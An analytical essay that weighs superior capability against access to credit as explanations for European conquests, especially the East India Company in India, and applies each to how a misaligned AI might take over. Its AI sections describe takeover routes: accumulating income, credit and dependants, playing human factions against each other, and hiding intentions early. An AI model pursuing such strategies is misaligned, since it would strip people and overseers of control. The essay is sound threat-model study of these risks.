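# Finance or superior capability: what the funding of European expansion implies for AI takeover by accumulating resources

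## Two explanations of European power and what each says about AI takeover

Between about 1500 and 1800, small groups of Europeans won control of ports, provinces and, in a few cases, whole empires in the Americas and Asia. Some historians credit better weapons, ships and tactics. Others think the Europeans who lasted were those who could raise money, keep their lenders' trust and go on paying for a war after the other side had run out of money. Writers on artificial intelligence now use these conquests as precedents for how an AI might come to rule over humans, and the kind of takeover they expect depends a good deal on which explanation they have absorbed.

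A chartered company was a trading company to which a state granted a monopoly and often the right to make war and sign treaties. The English East India Company, which existed from 1600 to 1874, started out buying goods in Asia and ended up governing most of India. This makes it the main example for anyone who thinks finance explains European conquest.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. "Takeover" is a looser term. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that he meant the overthrow of the world's governments "by force or by hook or by crook". He excluded futures in which people freely decide to share their society with AIs. His definition covers a resource-accumulation takeover, in which the AI gains control by building up money, property, computing power and a base of people who depend on it, with little or no open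 force until late in the process.

On the capability-superiority model, a small force wins because its technology, skill or cunning is better than its rivals'. On the capital-mobilization model, a force wins because it can raise more money than its rivals, more cheaply and for longer.

### Three conquistadors as a precedent

Writers on AI often take the capability-superiority model from a blog post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it while working at AI Impacts, a small research group, and he thought history contained counterexamples to a common assumption. The assumption is roughly that an AI will first appear in a laboratory with almost no money or property, so to take over the world it would need godlike intelligence or technology, enough to outweigh everyone else combined.

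Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He gained local allies who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. He then marched back to the coast and defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, and captured the city.

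Francisco Pizarro had even fewer soldiers, 168 in 1532, and faced the larger Inca empire, which a civil war and a plague were already tearing apart. He promised peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, and ruled through him and then through puppet emperors. The third man, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, planned in 1506 to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean and had largely done so by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several of his battles, the enemy had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

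Kokotajlo attributes European power to technology and to strategic and diplomatic cunning. He thinks technology alone was not enough. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them well and left, Kokotajlo doubts they would have conquered Mexico. In his view, the conquistadors also knew which promises they could break, which outrages people would put up with, and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions. He traces this cunning to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports around Africa, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with visitors of this sort.

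He draws four lessons from the cases. A small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly even though it has a minuscule share of the world's resources, its technology and cunning are only somewhat better, it knows very little about the place at first, and its members are fighting each other. He finds an AI counterpart for each. People with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up in charge. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare and propaganda might be enough, without any new physical weapon. An AI that began with a few facts about its makers could learn the rest as it went. Rival AIs might displace human beings while competing fiercely with each other.

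Kokotajlo's three cases are limited evidence. He says he is not a historian and had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began writing. He guessed from the first two cases that there must be a third, looked for one, and found it. This is some evidence for his view, since the guess could have been wrong, but he was looking for successes. When someone at a later talk asked about conquistadors who failed, he said that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered the Americas and starved. The Aztecs and Incas were the only two major empires there, so the conquistadors' perfect record against American empires consists of just two cases.

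The objection that gave Kokotajlo the most trouble came from two readers, Matthew Barnett and a commenter called Lucy.ea8, who argued that he had underrated disease. Smallpox and other Old World infections killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas. The force of the objection depends on how much power a state loses when most of its people die. If it loses power only in proportion to the deaths, the Spaniards were still vastly outnumbered and their victory still needs explaining. If its chain of command collapses, they were fighting an empire that had already fallen apart. Kokotajlo at first partly conceded, adding that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". Later, after reading what he called three giant history books, he withdrew the caveat and said that his original claims had been correct.

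The edit doesn't name the books or give the evidence that persuaded him, so readers have to rely on the post's own best reply, which is Afonso. Plague and civil war played no part in his success. But Afonso, the only one of the conquerors who succeeded without disease, also had the most modest goal. He wanted ports and never tried to conquer an empire.

Local allies raise a different problem, which came up in the discussion under Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The talk recast military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror convinces people to obey. The conqueror does this by beating rivals in battle and by offering a better Schelling point than they do, meaning an option that people settle on because they expect others to. On this view, nobody has to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next fight,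 possibly including former enemies.

A reply in the discussion said that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native, which hardly hurts the argument on this account. One commenter, drawing on the history book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, made a stronger objection. Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for outside help against the strongest local power. For years afterwards the Spaniards left local rulers and tribute systems mostly in place, and direct control took a very long time. From the viewpoint of Tlaxcala, the city-state that sheltered Cortés after his defeat, the Spaniards were auxiliaries in a local war. The Spaniards did eventually prevail, breaking treaties they had signed, but on this view "two years" is how long they took to topple a ruler and a poor guide to how long they took to establish their own rule.

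Kokotajlo also played down the Spaniards' technology. When Daniel Filan suggested that steel armour had made them nearly untouchable, Kokotajlo answered that many of them swapped it for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He still thought that technology had won them the wars, but considered it far from godlike.

Another questioner asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has conquered the whole world. The reply was that nobody owns all the money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Distance, language differences and fading loyalty limit large empires. The comparison with money, though made in passing, leads directly to the rival explanation.

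### Credit after the guns had evened out

The historian William Dalrymple's essay *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* (*seths* are bankers) explains how the East India Company, run from one small London office, replaced the Mughal and Maratha empires as the dominant power in India between 1756 and 1803. Outlook India published it to accompany his book *The Anarchy*. Military superiority is part of his explanation. In the 1740s, Indian infantry under European officers, firing in disciplined ranks, routed much larger cavalry forces. But by the mid-1760s the Marathas and the sultans of Mysore had nearly caught up, and in 1779 and 1780 they severely defeated the Company.

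From then on, Dalrymple argues, resources counted for more than tactics. The Company's advantage was its access to credit, which depended on steady land revenue and the willingness of Indian bankers to lend. Dalrymple quotes the historian Rajat Kanta Ray, who held that the Company stood out for recognizing the importance of paying its debts, and that lenders knew it had the largest revenue surplus in the country to offer as security. With this money, the Company could pay, feed and arm a very large army of Indian soldiers on time, which its rivals often could not do.

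So here too, local people supplied much of what the Europeans needed. The Tlaxcalans gave Cortés men because he offered a chance to bring down an overlord they hated. The bankers of Benares and Patna lent the Company money because it offered a safe place to put capital. It had to remain safe, since lenders who lost confidence could refuse the next loan.

In his Outlook India essay, Dalrymple cites other causes besides credit. These are the break-up of the Mughal empire, feuds among the Maratha houses, and the support of the British parliament, which supplied ships and soldiers to the East India Company, whose returning officials bought parliamentary seats. He argues that credit was decisive once the technological gap had closed, and grants that the gap existed at first. Someone who holds the capability-superiority model can accept all of this and reply that European guns made the later expansion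 possible.

The work of J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, would weaken that reply. He disputes the "military revolution" thesis, which Sarah Kinkel (2019) summarizes in *Empires of the Weak*, her review of Sharman's book of the same name. According to the thesis, guns and new fortress designs forced European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to keep ever larger and better-trained armies, and to build bureaucracies to manage them. On the usual account, Europeans then carried this superiority overseas. Sharman (2018) argues in *Myths of military revolution* that the expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the elements of this revolution. In his view, Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution because they won local support and, above all, because they deferred to powerful non-Western states.

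The publisher's summary of Sharman's book, carried in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, adds two causes: disease in the Americas, and European command of the sea, which came by default because Asian and African land powers did not much care about it. If that is right, Afonso's ports are a weaker precedent for AI takeover. Peter Gordon's review in Asian Review of Books, *Empires of the Weak*, stresses that until well into the eighteenth century Europeans outside the Americas held at best some coastal ports, often only because the local sovereign tolerated them. Gordon finds little of the history new but thinks Sharman connects it well.

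Some scholars still explain European power by superior arms. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* describes two schools and contrasts Sharman with Philip Hoffman of the California Institute of Technology, who attributes European conquest to military competition within Europe. Both sides accept that Europeans ruled most of the globe by 1914, but they disagree about when the European lead arose and what caused it.

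Sharman's case against the military-revolution explanation removes a rival to the capital-mobilization model but doesn't support that model. He attributes European expansion to local allies, deference to local rulers, disease and other powers' indifference to the sea. One of his examples counts against finance. According to Gordon's review, the Portuguese and the Habsburgs committed many men and much money to North Africa and lost both. Sharman also objects in *Myths of military revolution* that theories tracing Western expansion to economic causes often rely on the military revolution to link wealth to conquest. This is a fair objection, and a finance explanation has to identify what credit bought that won wars. But Sharman gives little weight to joint-stock companies and public debt, which let Europeans pool and borrow money on a large scale, and Dalrymple's account of the late eighteenth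 century depends on them.

### Setting the hosts against each other

A third idea borrows from both models. In the 2023 conversation with Shulman, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, said that India had many competing kingdoms, and that the Company allied with one against another and slowly gathered power until it had the subcontinent. He returned to the idea in an August 2025 episode, *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy* (Torenberg, Smith and Patel, 2025). According to the machine transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, his main worry is "the AI playing us off each other", as the Company did with India's provinces, until at some point people realize who controls the country.

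Shulman had already made a version of this argument, citing Kokotajlo's example of the conquistadors. He pointed out that the overwhelming majority of those who overthrew the Aztecs were locals, whom the Spaniards subjugated afterwards. An AI that could threaten some governments and offer technology to others might likewise leave much of the work of a takeover to human factions acting in their own interests. Countries that lag in AI would be tempted to trade a great deal for access to the best systems. He added, however, that the more an AI can strengthen each ally, the fewer allies it needs.

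In April 2025, also on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, whether an AI that was already getting rich would bother to take over. Erdil thought that AIs earning nearly all the income in an economy would gain little by seizing the rest, and would damage the rules they relied on to do business. Patel answered that the Company could also have gone on trading with the Mughals, but took over instead. Besiroglu replied that war is wasteful, so the parties would have every reason to negotiate. Patel thought the danger remained, because people who know they are outmatched may accept meagre concessions without fighting. Besiroglu was much less worried about a peaceful shift of that kind, which he thought might leave humans far richer. They disagree partly about what to call a takeover, including whether the term covers an AI gaining power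 by accumulating resources.

### What the models predict for AI

In Kokotajlo's cases, conquerors started with very little. Cortés, for example, had 500 men and no permission. An AI could likewise begin with next to nothing, provided that it was better than its opponents at something that decides conflicts and that its opponents distrusted one another. On the capital-mobilization model, it would need much more to start: an income it could pledge, a record of paying its debts, and some legal standing that let other people contract with it. The Company had a royal charter and shareholders from early on. An AI working inside a firm that investors already fund might get much of this from the firm. In Patel's account, the AI needs less of its own, only something to offer each faction, but it depends more on its surroundings, which have to be divided.

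The two explanations also predict very different speeds. Mexico's capital fell within about two years and the Indian Ocean ports within seven, though Spanish dominance in Peru took until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. The Company traded for a century and a half before it ruled a large province, and then needed nearly fifty more years to become the strongest power in India. These timescales need adjusting for AI, because a borrower's growth depends on how fast its business earns, and software may do business much faster than an eighteenth-century revenue office. The order of events does carry over to AI, with income and reputation coming first, then borrowing, then control.

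A takeover by superior capability would show few signs until late. Pizarro claimed to come in peace, and the Incas did not learn his intentions until the ambush. Shulman expects an AI planning a takeover to act secretly at first, because a large model runs on many specialized chips that are fairly easy to identify and attack. Accumulating resources through credit leaves far more evidence, because lenders want to see the borrower's accounts, contracts, property and debts. People who see this evidence may still not be alarmed. The Jain and Marwari bankers of northern India knew the East India Company's finances well, and what they saw made them want to lend.

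If superior capability decides whether an AI takeover succeeds, the people who could stop it are those who hold power at the very beginning, before the first victories bring in allies: the AI's developers, governments willing to move early, and perhaps rival AIs. Shulman doubts that any later insurgency could work. If capital decides, more people could stop it, and they have longer to act. Until the AI can fund and supply itself, lenders can call in loans, customers can leave, courts can refuse to enforce a contract, and a state can revoke the rights it granted. But the people with the power to refuse also profit from the arrangement, and each can expect that if they pull out, somebody else will take the business.

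## Whether credit or arms decided the wars for India

If money did not decide the East India Company's wars in India, it probably decided few of the other early European conquests. William Dalrymple's essay explains why Indian bankers liked lending to the Company but leaves open how much their money mattered once the fighting started. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy addressed this question in *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010), using estimates of revenue, debt and army sizes for the Company and its rivals.

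Roy begins by contrasting eighteenth-century India with Europe, where centuries of war had left states larger and better at collecting taxes. India's rulers also fought constantly and were desperate for money to do it, yet most ended up with less territory and income than before. Roy wants to explain why the Company was the one large exception.

### Revenue, debt and soldiers

The Company's most powerful rivals were the Marathas, a loose group of states in western and central India run by families of military commanders. Their nominal head was the Peshwa, a chief minister who governed from Poona. Roy estimates that in 1764 the Company's territories yielded about £3 million a year and the Peshwa's £4 million. By 1800 the Company was collecting £8 million, and the Peshwa still had £4 million. In 1818, when the Company took over the Peshwa's lands, it was collecting £13 million and he was collecting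 £1.6 million. The 1764 figure for the Company must be approximate, since the Mughal emperor granted it Bengal's taxes only in 1765.

The Peshwa's revenue fell mostly after 1800, in years that included the Maratha defeat of 1803, so defeat caused some of the fall. Roy thinks lost territory accounts for only part of it, because the Indian rulers were also losing control of the people who collected their taxes. The gap in 1800 is better evidence for the finance explanation, because it opened while the Peshwa's income was steady and before the wars that defeated him.

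The figures for the Indian states are much weaker. The Company kept regular accounts because Parliament wanted to know what its Indian ventures cost, but the Indian states' accounts are hard to find and even harder to interpret. Two estimates from the period put the revenue of all the Maratha states at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800. Roy thinks these are huge exaggerations. If they are anywhere near right, the Marathas as a group had more revenue than the Company just before the war that broke their power, though it was divided among several treasuries.

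All the major powers spent most of their revenue on war. Military costs took 81 per cent of the Company's revenue in 1796–97 and about 80 per cent of the Peshwa's around 1780. Awadh, a rich kingdom on the Gangetic plain, was paying 74 per cent of its revenue to the Company in return for protection. The Company spent about the same share of its revenue on war as its rivals did, but it had a larger income, and Awadh was paying for some of its troops.

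Even so, the Company couldn't pay for its wars out of income. Its interest-bearing debt rose from 120 per cent of a year's revenue in 1793 to over 300 per cent in 1809, then fell to 200 per cent by 1833. Revenue was growing too, so the debt itself rose even faster than the ratio. If revenue was no higher in 1793 and no lower in 1809 than it was in 1800, the Company added at least £14 million to its debt in those sixteen years, or nearly two years' revenue at the 1800 level. Spread evenly, that borrowing would have raised a military budget of about £6.5 million a year by only roughly a seventh. But this is a minimum, and the Company needed the money in the years when it was fighting Mysore and the Marathas, because it couldn't double its land taxes when a war began.

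According to Roy, the Company raised 90 per cent of its war finance in India, even though credit in England cost about 5 per cent, roughly half the Indian rate. The London money market supplied a larger share only after the wars for territory were over. This is evidence that the Company's advantage did not lie in bringing cheap European capital to India. It borrowed in the same market as its main rivals, where lenders could compare them.

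Debt capacity is the largest debt a borrower can carry, and it depends on the income the borrower can pledge and the interest rate lenders charge. The Marathas also borrowed heavily. Perhaps a quarter of their combined revenue in 1763–65 came from loans, and in the 1760s debt service took about a third of the Peshwa's net income. Roy thinks that the Maratha defeat by an Afghan-led coalition at Panipat in 1761 permanently affected these debts. In British India, debt service fell from nearly 20 per cent of revenue to 12 per cent during the decade of the last Maratha war. The comparison is loose because the two cases are half a century apart and the Maratha figure is a share of net income rather than revenue. Still, the Company carried a debt worth two or three years' revenue and spent a smaller part of its income on servicing it than the Peshwa did.

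The two sides also differed in what they could offer lenders. In the last two wars with the Company, the Maratha states raised money by mortgaging the right to grant land. A ruler who does this gets cash for one campaign but gives up some of the income that might have secured a loan for the next.

The Company spent much of the money on soldiers. It had 3,000 men at the battle of Plassey in 1757, about 70,000 late in the century and a standing army of 153,000 in 1808. The Marathas fielded about 70,000 at Panipat and 50,000 at Assaye in 1803. These numbers are not quite comparable, since a standing army includes men who are not at the battle. Roy estimates that Maratha reserves were much larger than 50,000, but that no more than a third could be assembled for any one battle. He doubts that the Company had the bigger army in the most important battles.

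He is sure that more of the Company's men were regulars. At Panipat, irregulars and camp-followers outnumbered the Maratha soldiers by eight to one. The Company's camp-followers outnumbered its soldiers by about three to one, according to a statement of 1791. Irregular horsemen supplied their own mounts and got no compensation if they lost them, so they avoided risk and preferred raiding. Commanders who paid their own troops counted on plunder, and their effort depended on whether there was any.

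Regular pay changed this, but it required a treasury that could plan years ahead. In Madras, the Company granted half-pay pensions after 22 years' service. Haidar Ali, who ruled Mysore from 1761, paid his cavalry fixed wages but, when short of money, cut the number of days he paid for and expected them to make up the rest by plunder. The Marathas financed the Panipat campaign partly by raiding Delhi, and their troops were starving by the time the battle began.

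### Similar guns on both sides

There is a respectable case that arms decided the wars. Roy draws on the military historians Geoffrey Parker and G. J. Bryant, the latter in a 2004 article on asymmetric warfare in India, who describe what the Europeans brought with them, including infantry formations, a clear command structure, professional officers, flintlock muskets, cast-iron cannon and artillery that could move with the army. These reinforce one another. Infantry who hold their ranks and fire in turn always have some loaded muskets when cavalry reach them, and they hold their ranks more reliably under officers whose careers depend on it. Light guns that keep up with the infantry can break an attack before it reaches them.

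Roy accepts that this knowledge was useful but doubts that it was decisive, because the Indian states acquired it too. Mahadaji Sindhia, the most powerful Maratha commander of his day, Tipu Sultan of Mysore, and later Ranjit Singh in Punjab all employed Europeans. Mysore made cast-iron cannon under European supervision. Indian rulers hired so many foreign officers that Roy sees no clear line between European and Indian military knowledge in the second half of the century. Battles became more one-sided even as the two sides' methods became more alike, which would be odd if methods decided the outcome.

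The Company's army was also largely Indian. A small number of Europeans commanded Indian infantry, and even at Plassey only about 900 of the 3,000 men were European. Kaushik Roy's *The Hybrid Military Establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* (2011) argues that the Company blended British institutions and techniques with local military traditions, and that it depended on South Asian manpower, animals and economic resources. The paper denies that early modern South Asia had a military revolution at all.

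The Company's Indian rivals never fully caught up, however, and some of the evidence is in Tirthankar Roy's own paper. Foreign officers brought divided loyalties. When Benoît de Boigne left Sindhia's service in 1795, the command weakened and split, and neither the ruler nor many of the officers trusted his successor. Mixed Indian and European command structures left units confused in battle. The Company's three main ports could cast more and better cannon than its enemies could, and the Bengal army had a near monopoly of saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder. In Bombay, labour contractors could gather carpenters and blacksmiths at short notice to build gun carriages, and merchants shipped in Bengal rice to feed the troops. So the Company did have an advantage in equipment around 1803, but mostly in supply, which it owed to its ports and to contractors who expected payment.

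The Company also had an undisputed advantage at sea. The decisive battles took place on land, so Roy doesn't credit the navy with winning them. But from its base at sea, the Company secured the coasts and river deltas, including the approaches to Bengal. This supports the capability-superiority model for the stage before the Company had much tax revenue to pledge.

Philip Hoffman, Sharman's opponent, makes a broader argument for arms. His article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* starts from the fact that Europeans dominated gunpowder technology by the 1700s, though it came from China and people across Eurasia used it expertly. Hoffman thinks constant competition among European states, historians' usual explanation, can't by itself explain why Europeans pushed the technology further than anyone else. He models war as a tournament that allows for learning by doing, in which political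 incentives and military conditions determine how much rulers put into the fighting.

Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) explains that in a tournament of this sort, the more resources a side spends on fighting, the more likely it is to win. Heavy spending also improves the technology through learning by doing, because armies that use guns a great deal find out how to make and use them better. After several generations of expensive war, a region has a technological lead that one could easily mistake for native ingenuity. Hoffman regards that lead as very important for conquest, since gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

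One can put Roy's figures into the simplest version of such a contest, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending:

*Chance of winning = own spending ÷ (own spending + rival's spending)*

A toy calculation, which leaves out skill, allies and luck, treats the Company's chance of winning as its share of the two sides' military spending. If the Company spent 81 per cent of its £8 million revenue on its military in 1800 and the Peshwa 80 per cent of his £4 million, its chance was about two in three. By 1818, with military costs at 65 per cent of £13 million against 80 per cent of £1.6 million, it was nearly nine in ten. But if the Company had faced all the Marathas at once in 1800, and their combined revenue was really £12 million to £16 million, its chance was only 34 to 40 per cent. The result depends heavily on whether the Marathas counted as one rival or several.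 Their chiefs often quarrelled, and Roy thinks the quarrels were partly a symptom of the same fiscal trouble, since chiefs withheld tribute from one another before they lost any land.

Hoffman's argument is partly compatible with the capital-mobilization model, because earlier spending produced Europe's better guns. The two models differ on when the spending has to happen. If Europe had already built up its lead in gunpowder weapons by 1750, a small European force could win in India with an advantage that two centuries of earlier taxes had paid for. This explanation fits the early battles best, because Plassey and Buxar (1764), the victory that led to the grant of Bengal's taxes, both came before the date Dalrymple gives for the Indian states catching up.

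Plassey is a doubtful example of superior arms. The ruler of Bengal had about 50,000 men, and the Company beat them with 3,000. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called it a transaction rather than a battle, because so much depended on a deal with the ruler's enemies at court, among them the Jagat Seth bankers. A small force did gain a great deal very quickly, as Kokotajlo's conquistadors did, but its advantage was partly in intrigue. Roy warns against treating intrigue as a European speciality. Every ancient Indian manual of statecraft recommends unprincipled intrigue as a weapon of war, and the Company's opponents had either read these manuals or learned the lesson without them.

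### Competing for the same soldiers

Randolf Cooper, in *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, gives a different account of what money did. He studied the war of 1803 battle by battle because he thought historians had covered such long periods that they mistook the outcome for an explanation. He disputes that the British won through better weapons, drill or doctrine, and regards 1803 as a surprising counterexample, showing that technological innovation and superior firepower could not guarantee victory.

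The war grew out of a quarrel among the Marathas. The Peshwa, Baji Rao II, needed protection from the Sindia (or Sindhia) and Holkar clans, whose armies were stronger than his. He signed the Treaty of Bassein, giving up his autonomy in return for British troops. He apparently thought he could use the British to recover power and then get rid of them. The treaty let the Governor-General, Richard Wellesley, present a war against the other Maratha leaders as the defence of a legitimate ally. By the end of the war the British held Delhi and the Mughal emperor, and Cooper thinks no Indian power after 1803 had any hope of driving them back to their coastal enclaves.

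Cooper describes the Maratha armies as professional forces that recruited Hindus of every caste, Muslims, Sikhs and Christians from all over the subcontinent. They competed directly with the British for the loyalty of these men, which is why his subtitle refers to a struggle for control of the South Asian military economy. Rulers could hire trained infantry, which helps explain how the Indian states caught up so fast, but a richer rival could also hire that infantry away.

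In 1803 Wellesley issued a proclamation that invited European officers in Maratha service to leave it and promised to provide for those who did. Cooper gives a chapter to this "coming in" and prints the proclamation in an appendix, along with the pension records of mercenaries. A pension was worth something to an officer only if he expected that the Company could still pay it in twenty years. When he weighed its offer against the pay a Maratha chief owed him, he was judging credit much as a banker does when deciding whom to lend to. An army that depends on hired experts loses a good deal of its strength when they leave, even if its cannon are excellent.

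How far this decided the war is harder to establish. According to a bookseller's description, Cooper's book concludes that victory in 1803 depended as much on finance, diplomacy, politics and intelligence as on manoeuvre in the field. Roy found that hiring from other armies was not the Company's preferred way to recruit. It enlisted peasants from Awadh and Benares and trained them itself, while its rivals recruited survivors of defeated armies, Mahadaji Sindhia after Panipat and Ranjit Singh after the Maratha battles of 1803. On this evidence, the Company's money helped it most by keeping an army together for decades, and buying enemy officers was a useful extra.

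Cooper complains that military historians treated victory as proof of Western military superiority and then used that superiority to explain the victory. Supporters of the finance explanation could make the same mistake by reasoning that because the Company won and was solvent enough to keep borrowing, its solvency must have caused the victory. To avoid this circularity, they need some reason to think that lenders gave the Company something it would not have had anyway.

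### Did credit follow taxes or produce them?

Roy thinks credit mostly did not decide the wars for India. Many historians of the period have argued that Indian merchants and bankers had become powerful within the regional states, that their interests were closer to the Company's than to the nobility's, and that their support helped the Company win. Roy objects that banker support is hardly an independent cause of a regime's stability and that "the causation should run the other way". Bankers lend to rulers who collect their taxes and look likely to survive. If so, states were well financed because they were already strong, and banker support adds nothing to the explanation of why they won.

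He gives three supporting reasons. The Indian regimes depended on private lenders as much as the Company did, so a rising class of financiers should have strengthened them too. Indian businessmen and the Company often distrusted each other, which doesn't fit the idea of a natural alliance. Finally, he thinks nobody had yet shown how a wealthy private sector affects the outcome of a battle. This last reason seems weaker than the others, given his own discussion of regular pay, pensions and supply contracts.

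Karen Leonard took the opposite view in a 1979 article on what she called the "great firm" theory of the Mughal empire's decline. She argued that large Indian banking firms were indispensable allies of the Mughal state, and that many of its nobles and officials depended on them directly. Between about 1650 and 1750, in her account, the firms shifted their money and political support towards regional rulers and the East India Company, which helped to bankrupt the empire and bring it down.

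J. F. Richards replied in 1981 that the Mughal treasury was funded by its own taxes and reserves and had never relied on bankers as much as Leonard's argument required. This matters for the finance model because a state that doesn't depend on loans can't fall when lenders withdraw them. Leonard could answer that the nobles and officials depended on credit even if the emperor did not, and that an empire whose officers can't pay their men is in trouble even if the central treasury is full.

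According to estimates that Roy collected, the provinces of the Mughal empire yielded about £26 million in the 1660s and £38 million in 1707–09. The empire began to disintegrate within a few years of the emperor Aurangzeb's death in 1707, so its estimated revenue was at its highest just before it broke up. Taxable land plainly wasn't enough to keep it together. This fits Leonard's explanation, which blames bankers, but it fits Roy's equally well, which blames the commanders and landlords who stood between the emperor and the peasants and were starting to keep more of the revenue for themselves.

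The Mughal successor states are stronger evidence that credit was not enough. Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad emerged from the empire's break-up with fairly advanced banking, and their rulers could borrow. Bengal and Awadh also had some of the best land in India. Yet these states spent the middle of the eighteenth century paying tribute to more warlike neighbours or making alliances against them, and Bengal became the Company's first major conquest.

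Roy attributes the difference to institutions. Indian rulers usually paid their commanders by giving them the taxes of a district. This saved money in the short run, but each war made rulers more dependent on their commanders, so they gave away more taxes and had less money of their own for the next war. Roy thinks this is how constant fighting shrank the Indian states when similar fighting had enlarged the European ones. Haidar Ali and Tipu Sultan saw the problem and tried to bring Mysore's taxes under central control. Tipu's surviving regulations contain many orders to village officers and clerks whom he evidently did not trust and could not remove.

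As an outsider, the Company had no local commanders to reward or inherited bargains to honour. It treated landlords' estates as property it could sell if the landlords fell behind on tax, and it made this arrangement permanent in 1793. Bengal's revenue rose from about £2 million to over £5 million within 25 years of the takeover. According to Roy, the entire increase came from taking more from the landlords, not from larger harvests.

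Geography helped the Company. Roy estimates that the best land on the Gangetic floodplain was perhaps four times as productive as the dry interior. Bengal yielded about £52 of revenue per square mile in 1795, against £14 for the reduced kingdom of Mysore in 1799. A ruler with rich, compact territory spends less on governing for each pound of income. But the Peshwa's lands yielded £33 to £42 per square mile, so geography alone can't explain why the Company's income more than doubled while its rival's stood still. In the published version of the paper, Roy (2013) attributes the Company's success to an interaction of taxable resources, rivals' strategies and institutional choices, and does not list credit as a cause.

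Credit probably helped decide the wars, but in a subordinate role. Roy argues convincingly that lenders trusted the Company because of Bengal, and that a ruler with no revenue would have spent their money and defaulted. But the Company's debt rose from 120 per cent of its revenue to over 300 per cent in sixteen years of intermittent war, so credit did more than follow taxes. Lenders were advancing money against income the Company did not yet have, some of which came from territory it conquered in the meantime. About four-fifths of its revenue already went to the army, so it had little besides loans to draw on.

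Credit multiplied an income that the Company had to win first. It won its first large income in Bengal between 1757 and 1765, with command of the sea, a few thousand disciplined troops and a conspiracy at a rich and divided court. Its charter and shareholders had given it a start, but its later borrowing depended on taxes that it had not obtained by borrowing. The India Forum's *What Made the East India Company So Successful?* (2022) points out that the Company then no longer needed its own money even to buy goods for export, because Bengal's land revenue paid for them. The Spanish and Portuguese conquests came before these financial institutions and fit the model poorly.

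The Indian record suggests that, for a misaligned AI, the hard part of taking over by accumulating resources would be getting the first income. The Company got its best income through a venture that no bank would have financed on its merits. An AI might find this easier if it could earn a large income by ordinary trade, though trade alone never brought the Company close to ruling India.

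## How borrowing prolongs a war and speeds accumulation

Bengal's taxes gave the East India Company an income, and lenders let it spend several years of that income in advance. A loan keeps an army in the field after the tax money has run out, and it lets a business use more capital than it owns. Simple arithmetic shows the size of both benefits, and the interest rate matters far more to the army than to the business.

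### How long a side can keep paying

A borrower who sets aside a fixed sum every year for interest can go on borrowing until the interest uses up the whole sum. So long as lenders are happy to leave their money where it is, that point marks the borrower's debt capacity:

*Debt capacity = yearly income pledged to lenders ÷ interest rate*

Two imaginary states each collect 4 million a year in taxes and promise lenders a fifth of it, or 800,000. One borrows at 5 per cent interest and can carry a debt of 16 million, while the other borrows at 10 per cent and can carry 8 million. When they go to war, each has to borrow 2 million a year on top of its remaining income. The state that pays 5 per cent can fight for eight years and its enemy for four, though their taxes and spending are the same. This assumes that each state sets aside the whole 800,000 from the start. If they spend the part not yet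 needed for interest on the war, they last about ten years and about five.

Staying power, meaning how long a side can keep paying for a conflict, therefore depends on lenders' confidence as well as on taxes, and that confidence can fall quickly. Suppose the state with the cheaper loans has fought for six years. It owes 12 million and can borrow 4 million more, enough for two years. Then it loses a battle, and lenders start asking for 8 per cent. Its debt capacity drops to 10 million, less than it already owes. If its old loans have a fixed rate and many years to run, they still cost it 600,000 a year, and the remaining 200,000 of its pledge supports 2.5 million of new debt, enough for fifteen months of war. If the old loans fall due every year, it has to replace them at 8 per cent, and it can't pay the 960,000 in interest even though its taxes haven't changed. Lenders can foresee this, so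 each has a reason to ask for his money before the others do.

The rate the Company paid on its debt gives a rough idea of how far its lenders trusted it. Roy's figures for its debt service and total debt imply a rate of 6 or 7 per cent, well below what was usual in India, though the dates of the two figures don't quite match.

### Why lenders trust some states more

Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, explain the difference in rates by credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. Under liberal institutions, the government's creditors can punish leaders who default. A king who can cancel his debts on his own faces no such check, so lenders charge him more or refuse to lend. A state with good credit can raise more money from the same economy. It can also borrow during a war and spread the taxes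 over later years, while a state without credit has to raise taxes sharply during the fighting, which damages the economy that funds the war. Schultz and Weingast argue that this becomes a large advantage over a long rivalry, and they explore the claim in the Anglo-French rivalry of 1688–1815 and in the Cold War.

According to an essay on MR Online, the British government borrowed at 3 or 4 per cent while the kings of France paid 6 per cent or more, and Britain consistently outspent France despite having a much smaller tax base. A pound of yearly tax covers the interest on about £29 of debt at 3.5 per cent but only about £17 at 6 per cent, so France had to pledge roughly 1.7 times as much tax to borrow the same amount.

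In a piece for the Hoover Institution, Weingast and Schultz argue that liberal states win whenever they get into a protracted fight with authoritarian ones. But there have been few such rivalries, and in the Cold War the United States had both the larger economy and the better credit, so it is hard to tell which mattered.

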